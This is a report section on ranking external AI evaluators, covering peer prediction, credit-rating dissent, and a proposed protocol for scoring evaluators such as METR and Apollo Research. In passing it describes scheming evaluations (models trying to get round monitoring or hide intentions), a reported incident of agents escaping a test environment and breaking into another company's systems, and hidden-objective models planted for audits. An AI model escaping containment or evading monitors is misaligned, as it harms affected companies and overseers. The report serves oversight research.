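Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that peer prediction can be worse than a much simpler scheme. In that scheme, the organiser checks a few randomly chosen answers against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant who regrades some student-marked essays. A rater whose answer is checked earns the reward only if it agrees with the trusted source. Everyone else gets the reward automatically. Gao and colleagues show that this gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction methods, while using less of the trusted source's time.

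Suppose a proper survey costs Marta £100 of her time and is right 90% of the time, while a glance from the street is right 60% of the time. If the organiser checks one house in ten, the survey raises her chance of getting the reward by 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percentage points, so it is worth doing if the reward is more than about £3,300. If the organiser checks half the houses, a reward of £670 is enough. Her reward doesn't depend on what the other surveyors say, so they can't protect themselves by all saying "sound".

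The scheme needs some truth to check raters against. When nobody can check the answers to the real questions, the organiser can mix in anchor questions, which have checkable answers. This keeps raters honest on the real questions only if they can't tell which are which. A rater may also be good at questions with clear answers and poor at the others.

Some newer forms of peer prediction answer part of the objection by comparing two raters over several items. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that pay zero on average when two raters' reports are unrelated, and never pay more on average when a rater distorts what they saw. Under such a rule, inspectors who always say "sound" earn nothing on average.

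Kong's determinant rule is an example. Two inspectors judge four bridges, which the organiser divides into two pairs. A pair scores 0 unless each inspector calls one of its bridges sound and the other cracked. In that case, it scores +1 if the inspectors agree about which bridge is cracked and −1 if they disagree. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores.

For yes-or-no reports, Aznag and colleagues prove that no useful rule of this kind works with a fixed number of three or fewer items. With four or five items, Kong's rule is the only one, apart from rescaled versions of it, and with six or more there are others. If the number of items can vary at random, a different rule needs fewer than three items on average. These results assume that the items are of the same general kind and that each rater treats them all the same way.

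Four items are enough to make honesty pay on average, but they provide very little information about a particular rater. If half of all bridges are cracked and both inspectors are right 80% of the time, they earn +1 about 6% of the time, −1 about 2% of the time and nothing otherwise. The average payment is 0.03. An organiser would need many more bridges to tell which inspectors were good.

The rule also doesn't prevent raters from coordinating on something irrelevant. If half the bridges have fresh paint, both inspectors can call those sound and the others cracked. Their reports then always match, and their average payment is 0.25, nearly eight times what they would earn by inspecting properly. A spot check would catch them, because the paint doesn't show whether a bridge is cracked.

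### Whether early dissent costs business

Raters also respond to whoever pays them. Most governments pay for their own credit ratings, and an agency that downgrades a country may lose it as a client. Turkey, for example, ended its contract with S&P in January 2013 after a series of downgrades. *First-mover disadvantage* (Klusak, Kraemer and Vu, 2020) tests whether the first agency to downgrade a country is especially at risk of losing it as a client.

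They used ratings of 102 countries by S&P, Moody's and Fitch from January 2000 to January 2019, and found 55 episodes in which all three agencies downgraded the same country within about five years, after a period of upgrades or stable ratings. S&P downgraded first in 35 of these episodes, Moody's in 12 and Fitch in 8. They then divided the world into three regions and calculated the ratio of countries S&P rated to countries Moody's rated in each. They checked whether this ratio was lower three years after S&P downgraded a country in the region, and whether it was lower still if S&P had downgraded first.

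A downgrade was associated with a fall of 0.009 in the ratio, after allowing for differences between years and regions. Moody's rated 39 countries per region on average, so this is about a third of one client. Being first was associated with a further fall of 0.013, but this estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero. A second analysis, based on the number of downgrades each month, also found a clear effect of downgrades in general but no clear effect of being first. According to the paper's summary, the first mover is penalized, but the results support only the weaker claim that S&P lost clients relative to Moody's after downgrades, whoever moved first. Neither analysis found a clear loss relative to Fitch.

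Even the weaker claim is uncertain. The ratio has only 51 values, one for each region in each of 17 years, but the main analysis treats them as hundreds of thousands of separate observations, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are. The ratio also falls when Moody's wins a new client, even if S&P loses nobody. A more direct test would be to check which of the countries S&P downgraded later cancelled.

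The study also leaves out dissenters whose rivals never follow them, because it counts an agency as a first mover only if both rivals later downgrade the same country. These dissenters may lose more business than the first movers, and an agency can't know beforehand whether its rivals will follow.

Raters who dissent early can face prosecution as well as lose clients. Italian prosecutors charged analysts from S&P and Fitch with market manipulation after the agencies downgraded Italy. The court acquitted them all, but the case took five years. The reward for early dissent would have to outweigh risks like these, which would be easier if the people who relied on the ratings also paid for them.

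## Ranking external evaluators of AI systems

External evaluators of AI systems are in a similar position to credit rating agencies. They usually depend on the developers they assess for access to the system, and often for payment too, and they could lose both if they report an unwelcome finding. But unlike a bad credit, which eventually defaults, an unacceptable risk may never become apparent.

### What evaluators judge

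Some evaluators are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten government institutes belong to an international network that has published three joint testing exercises. Others are non-profits, such as METR, which tests the most capable models, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Commercial firms also sell audits of AI systems.

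Buck, who works at the AI safety research group Redwood, distinguishes two jobs that people often treat as one. Some evaluators generate facts, for example by testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Others analyse evidence, as METR did when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. He isn't sure that any organisation should do both, since they seem to require very different skills.

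Later events can show whether many of an evaluator's factual claims were right. If an evaluator reports that a model can't find a certain kind of security flaw, and a user gets it to find one a month later, the evaluator was wrong. It is harder to test the opinion that the chance of a catastrophe is acceptable. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the lower figure were right.

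Other judgements fall in between. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether its models subvert attempts to align and control them. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency toward it, that the models never attempted it during use inside the company, and that the developer would detect the reasoning behind it. A single incident would refute the third claim, but a clean record confirms it only if the fourth is also true, because otherwise an attempt may have gone unnoticed.

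### How people choose evaluators now

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the findings. The accord names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. On December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

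In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she describes the gap accurately.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of two new laws, argued that the state can't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Under her law, AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or assign staff who, in the past 12 months, were responsible at the company for the matter being audited. The other law, SB 813, creates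 a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials. Governor Newsom has since ordered the registry to open in 2027. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, but Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement.

Some evaluators now work inside AI developers. Six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. In November OpenAI announced similar but more limited arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State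 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

These schemes use fairly similar criteria for a good evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires expertise and independence, including no equity in Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists the company's other two requirements, access and freedom to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add rigorous methods and clear reporting. They also define four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor takes less on trust, and say that the top two aren't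 yet feasible.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's tools share components with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the overall grade. An audit therefore gets 0 if the auditor uses the developer's model to read logs that the audited system wrote about itself, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

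Most of these criteria describe conditions that ought to make an evaluator accurate, but don't measure whether its past judgements held up. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' quality, and want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. But nobody seems to have published a proposal to score AI evaluators by whether their peers later come round to them. The protocol that follows was devised for this report, and nobody has tried it.

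### A protocol

An independent organiser could run it in seven steps.

1. The developer freezes a copy of the system, including the model, its safeguards and the monitoring around it.
2. The organiser asks every evaluator the same numerical question about this copy.
3. Each evaluator submits a sealed first judgement, with reasons, by a common deadline.
4. The peers test the copy again by different methods, without seeing one another's judgements.
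5. Each peer records a dated second judgement and explains any change, or confirms that they looked again and changed nothing.
6. The organiser calculates each evaluator's gap-closing slope, leaving out peers who share its staff, funders or tools.
7. The organiser mixes in anchor questions and scores those separately.

It would be better to ask evaluators, "What is the probability that this system, used inside the company for six months under its present safeguards, will try to get round its monitoring at least once?" than to ask only whether the risk is acceptable. Two evaluators might both put a risk at 0.1% but differ on whether that is too much, and no further testing would resolve their disagreement.

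The scale used to measure a peer's movement matters when the probabilities are small. Suppose an evaluator says 1%, a peer says 0.01%, and the peer later moves to 0.1%. On an ordinary scale, the peer has closed 9% of the gap. On a logarithmic scale, the peer has closed half of it, because each tenfold increase counts equally. The logarithmic scale seems better for rare disasters, since a tenfold increase in estimated risk is a large change of opinion, but it cannot score an answer of zero. The choice of scale could also change the ranking, so the organiser should announce it beforehand.

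The organiser also has to say what evaluators should do when information is missing. Buck says that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies' safety practices, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. Assuming the worst gives companies a reason to disclose more, while a best guess is more useful to someone who wants to know the risk. If one evaluator assumes the worst and another guesses, their ratings may converge when the company discloses more, but this would not show that either was the better judge.

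Well-documented cases of AI evaluators who disagreed about the same system and then revised their views are hard to find. The closest is the exercise where Cooper and her colleagues revised their ratings of critiques. Much of the change came from clearing up different readings of the text. An organiser who recorded only the ratings would have thought the raters had learned something about the arguments. The written reasons in step 5 would help an organiser tell whether a peer had found new evidence or had misread the question.

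Even when judgements are sealed, an evaluator who finds something dangerous can warn the developer at once, as long as the peers who will make the second judgements don't hear the conclusion. The organiser may still need to tell those peers where to look.

### How many systems and peers it would take

Suppose that two evaluators are like raters A and B, with error variances of 1 and 4 and slopes of 1/3 and 1/6. A peer–system pair is one peer's two judgements of one system. If the errors are normally distributed, the variance of a slope estimated from *n* independent pairs is

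(variance of the moves that the gap doesn't explain) / (*n* × average squared gap).

This is (2/3) / 3*n* = 0.222/*n* for A and (5/6) / 6*n* = 0.139/*n* for B. If the two estimates are also independent of each other, the variance of their difference is the sum, 0.361/*n*. The true difference of 1/6 equals two standard errors when

*n* = 4 × 0.361 / (1/6)² = 52.

Each evaluator therefore needs about 52 pairs. A and B needed only about 30 houses because they scored the same houses against the same peers, so part of the luck affected both slopes alike.

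With 52 pairs each, the evaluators would come out in the right order about 98% of the time, but the estimated difference between them would exceed two standard errors only half the time. The next table shows how the number of pairs needed changes.

| Situation | Pairs for each evaluator |
|---|---|
| A and B as described | 52 |
| The same, with three peers judging each system | 66 |
| The same as the first, but with an 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors | 105 |
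| B's error variance is 1.5 instead of 4 | 750 |

Three peers who judge the same system provide less information than three who judge different ones, because the evaluator's own error is the same in all three gaps. The 66 pairs come from 22 systems. Adding more peers helps less and less, and even with an unlimited number we would still need about seven systems.

Six developers signed the White House accord. If each submitted two systems a year and every system had three suitable peers, collecting 22 systems would take almost two years, plus the wait for the second judgements. About 14 systems would be enough if both evaluators judged the same systems against the same three peers. This is manageable only for evaluators as different as A and B. Telling apart evaluators with error variances of 1 and 1.5 would take more than 20 years at 36 pairs a year.

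Few of today's assessments would count toward these totals, because the evaluators rarely answer the same question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and METR come closest to being peers, but they are only two organisations.

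The organiser could get more data by asking several questions about each system, but an evaluator who is too relaxed about one danger may be too relaxed about others. If *n* errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth about 2.7. This formula is only a rough guide to what happens to a slope, but it shows why a long questionnaire can't replace a larger number of systems.

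Anchor questions can distinguish evaluators with far less data. An organiser might ask how many of 200 unpublished programming tasks the system will complete, or whether outside testers will get round its safeguards within 30 days. If the answers are exact numbers and the evaluators' errors are as large as on the main question, about 15 anchor questions each would separate A from B by two standard errors. The assumption about errors is the weak point, because predicting a test score may take different skills from judging whether a model would hide its intentions. Later convergence is one of the few ways to find out whether evaluators who do well on the first also do well on the second.

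### Models that change and evaluators who see different things

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. This is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to use the system now, but it matters less for ranking evaluators, because peers can still test a frozen copy after the developer has replaced the product. The developer has to keep that copy secure, though, and let people back in to test it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one lasting four months. Unless the contracts provide for later access, the systems may never be judged again.

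A stronger objection is that testing a frozen copy misses much of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into another company's systems. That incident happened earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

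Developers could partly answer this objection by saving copies of the model from several stages of training, along with the logs and monitoring rules, but they can't save a copy of their staff's habits. The protocol is therefore better suited to judging models than companies, although embedded evaluators may have the most to contribute on companies' practices.

Unequal access also causes a problem, because it can make equally skilled evaluators rank differently. Suppose one has employee-like access and an error variance of 1, while the other can use only the public version and has an error variance of 4. Their slopes will be 1/3 and 1/6, and swapping their access would swap their slopes. Someone deciding which report to believe may not mind, since the better-informed report is more accurate, but a regulator deciding whom to license would be rewarding evaluators for the access their contracts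 give them.

A simple adjustment for access would not solve this, because an adjustment that is fair for one kind of judgement would be unfair for another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor had access to, how many questions it could ask and how large it was. More questions and a larger auditor mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer.

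Evaluators can differ greatly in how much access they get. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. If a peer later got fuller access and reached a different conclusion, that would be weak evidence of how well the three had used their own access.

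Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each of the government institutes' joint exercises also ran the models, so these exercises are less equal than they look. Kenya's institute helped to design and translate tasks, but has no documented role in running a model. If one institute produces the outputs and several others mark them, a mistake in how it ran the model affects everyone's score. It would be safer to rank evaluators only against others with the same access, and to give the peers who make the second judgements at least as much access as the evaluators had. Otherwise an embedded evaluator may be right about something its peers cannot see.

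### Shared tools and shared misses

Many evaluators use language models to mark the outputs of other language models, so a weakness in a popular model could affect several evaluators at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this with a common-shock model, which they take from the study of safety systems in engineering. Let *g* be the probability that a shared component makes everyone miss a fault, and *q* the probability that an evaluator otherwise misses it for reasons of its own. All *k* evaluators then miss it with probability

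*g* + (1 − *g*)*q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

Adding evaluators shrinks the second part but leaves *g* unchanged.

The estimate of *g* uses an earlier study in which nine language-model judges from seven model families together provided about as much information as two independent judges. The formula for correlated errors then gives a correlation of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of faults, *g* is 4.6% under the model.

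| Number of evaluators | All miss the fault if independent | All miss it with the shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 9 | almost never | 4.6% |

These numbers are only indicative, because the judges were marking generated text rather than auditing AI systems, and 4.6% is the highest value of *g* consistent with the correlation. However, even evaluators with nothing in common may miss the same difficult cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance.

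When every evaluator misses a fault, they don't disagree about it, so the slope can't reward or penalise anyone for it. A weakness that an evaluator shares with its peers can also inflate its slope when they do disagree. Suppose B and the peers' new tests both rely on language-model judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44, while A relies on human specialists. B's slope rises from 0.17 to 0.27. A is still ahead at 0.33, but separating them now takes more than 300 pairs per evaluator instead of 52. If the correlation is above about 0.71, B overtakes A.

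This is why the new tests in step 4 have to use different methods, and a judge from another company may not be different enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander would rather have fixed programs that anyone can rerun do the most important checks. In their calculations, an outside firm that uses the developer's own family of models catches and reports 8.9% of the hidden-instruction attacks that the audited system missed. A firm that combines another company's model with fixed checks catches and reports 77.3%. These percentages follow from values they assumed, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. Fixed checks also catch only the faults that someone thought to check for.

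### Connected peers and chosen evaluators

The protocol excludes peers who share staff or funders with the evaluator, but in such a small field this could leave almost nobody. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors. People who worked out together what a good audit looks like may well share assumptions, although this doesn't mean that they copy one another's risk estimates, and the paper states that its authors don't all endorse every claim.

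If we excluded evaluators with these links, METR's remaining peers among the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would be Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture. SecureBio is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, so neither is working on the same questions as METR. A rule this strict leaves too few peers, but relaxing it lets shared errors affect the ranking. The organiser could calculate the ranking with and without the exclusion and publish it only if the order stays the same.

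The evaluators' contracts make it harder to check for such links. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. These rules may be reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but they mean that outsiders will often see a changed number without the full reason for it. An organiser bound by the same confidentiality terms would have to read the reasons for them.

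The bigger problem is probably that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, a concern CNA attributes to experts. Suppose three equally good evaluators each have an unbiased estimate of the risk with an error variance of 1, and the developer learns their rough views and hires the least worried. That evaluator's estimate will be too low by about 0.85 on average, even if all three report their views honestly. If the developer chooses the second-round peers in the same way, their estimates will also be too low, and the first evaluator will appear to have been right from the start.

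Selection also removes data, because a developer who dislikes a warning may not invite the evaluator back, and other evaluators may never get access to the system it warned about. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from choosing auditors likely to favour them, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. To rank evaluators fairly, the organiser would have to go further and randomly assign both the evaluators and the second-round peers from a qualified pool. Neither company currently does this.

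### Other ways to test an evaluator

One alternative is to plant flaws and see which evaluators find them. Goyal and colleagues mention an auditing game in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but a team that could only send it questions did not. Goyal and colleagues applied the same principle on a larger scale by training 1,650 simple models with different degrees of unequal treatment. They knew the right answer for each model, so they could measure their artificial auditors' errors directly.

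If one evaluator finds 80% of planted flaws and another finds 60%, testing each on about 40 flaws would put their scores two standard errors apart. The organiser can produce that many flaws in months, without waiting for anyone to change their mind. Some systems in the test must have no planted flaw, because otherwise an evaluator who flagged every system would get a perfect score. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly ask auditors to report their false alarm rate alongside what they can detect.

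Real flaws may not resemble planted ones. An evaluator could become good at finding the sort of hidden objective that researchers know how to train into a model and still miss one that arose by accident. Anchor questions have the same limitation. But planted flaws test the evaluator on the actual task of finding something wrong and can expose a mistake that all the evaluators share.

Replication is a good way to judge evaluators who produce facts. If one team reports that a model completed 30 of 100 tasks, a second team with the same access can repeat the test and see whether it gets a similar number. This catches careless work quickly. It won't catch a fault in the tasks if both teams use the same ones, and it doesn't test the judgement about whether 30 out of 100 is dangerous.

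de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a way to test an evaluator without any correct answers. The "No-Data Algorithm" applies to yes-or-no labels based on a known list of criteria. Suppose an evaluator labels a conversation "deceptive" because the model made a false statement and then hid it. The evaluator must produce a second conversation that is similar in the relevant ways. A verifier then chooses at random between two checks. One is whether parts of the new conversation match the original on each criterion, and the other is whether the complete set of results is the same. An evaluator who is bluffing may be able to prepare for one check but not for both.

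According to the paper's proof, the chance of missing a bluff falls to (1/4)<sup>*r*</sup> after *r* rounds, or about 1.6% after three. In a test on strings of zeros and ones, a simple program passed for all the items of a kind it had learned to label and for 5% of an unfamiliar kind. A language model passed for 81% of the first kind and 28% of the second. The algorithm can therefore expose an evaluator who doesn't understand the criteria. But if people have to invent criteria because nobody knows the true ones, the guarantee covers only the invented criteria, as de Wynter acknowledges. An evaluator could apply a checklist for catastrophic risk perfectly even if the checklist left out what later went wrong.

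Accreditation is the easiest of these methods to introduce, because evaluators don't need a track record to apply. It can keep out firms with obvious conflicts of interest or no relevant expertise. But it doesn't show which of two qualified evaluators is more accurate, and it may favour the firms that are best at paperwork. A registry could, however, collect the data for a better test. California will require registered auditors to keep their reports for ten years. If it also required them to file a sealed numerical judgement with each report, those judgements could later be compared with new tests, incidents and the revised opinions of other auditors.
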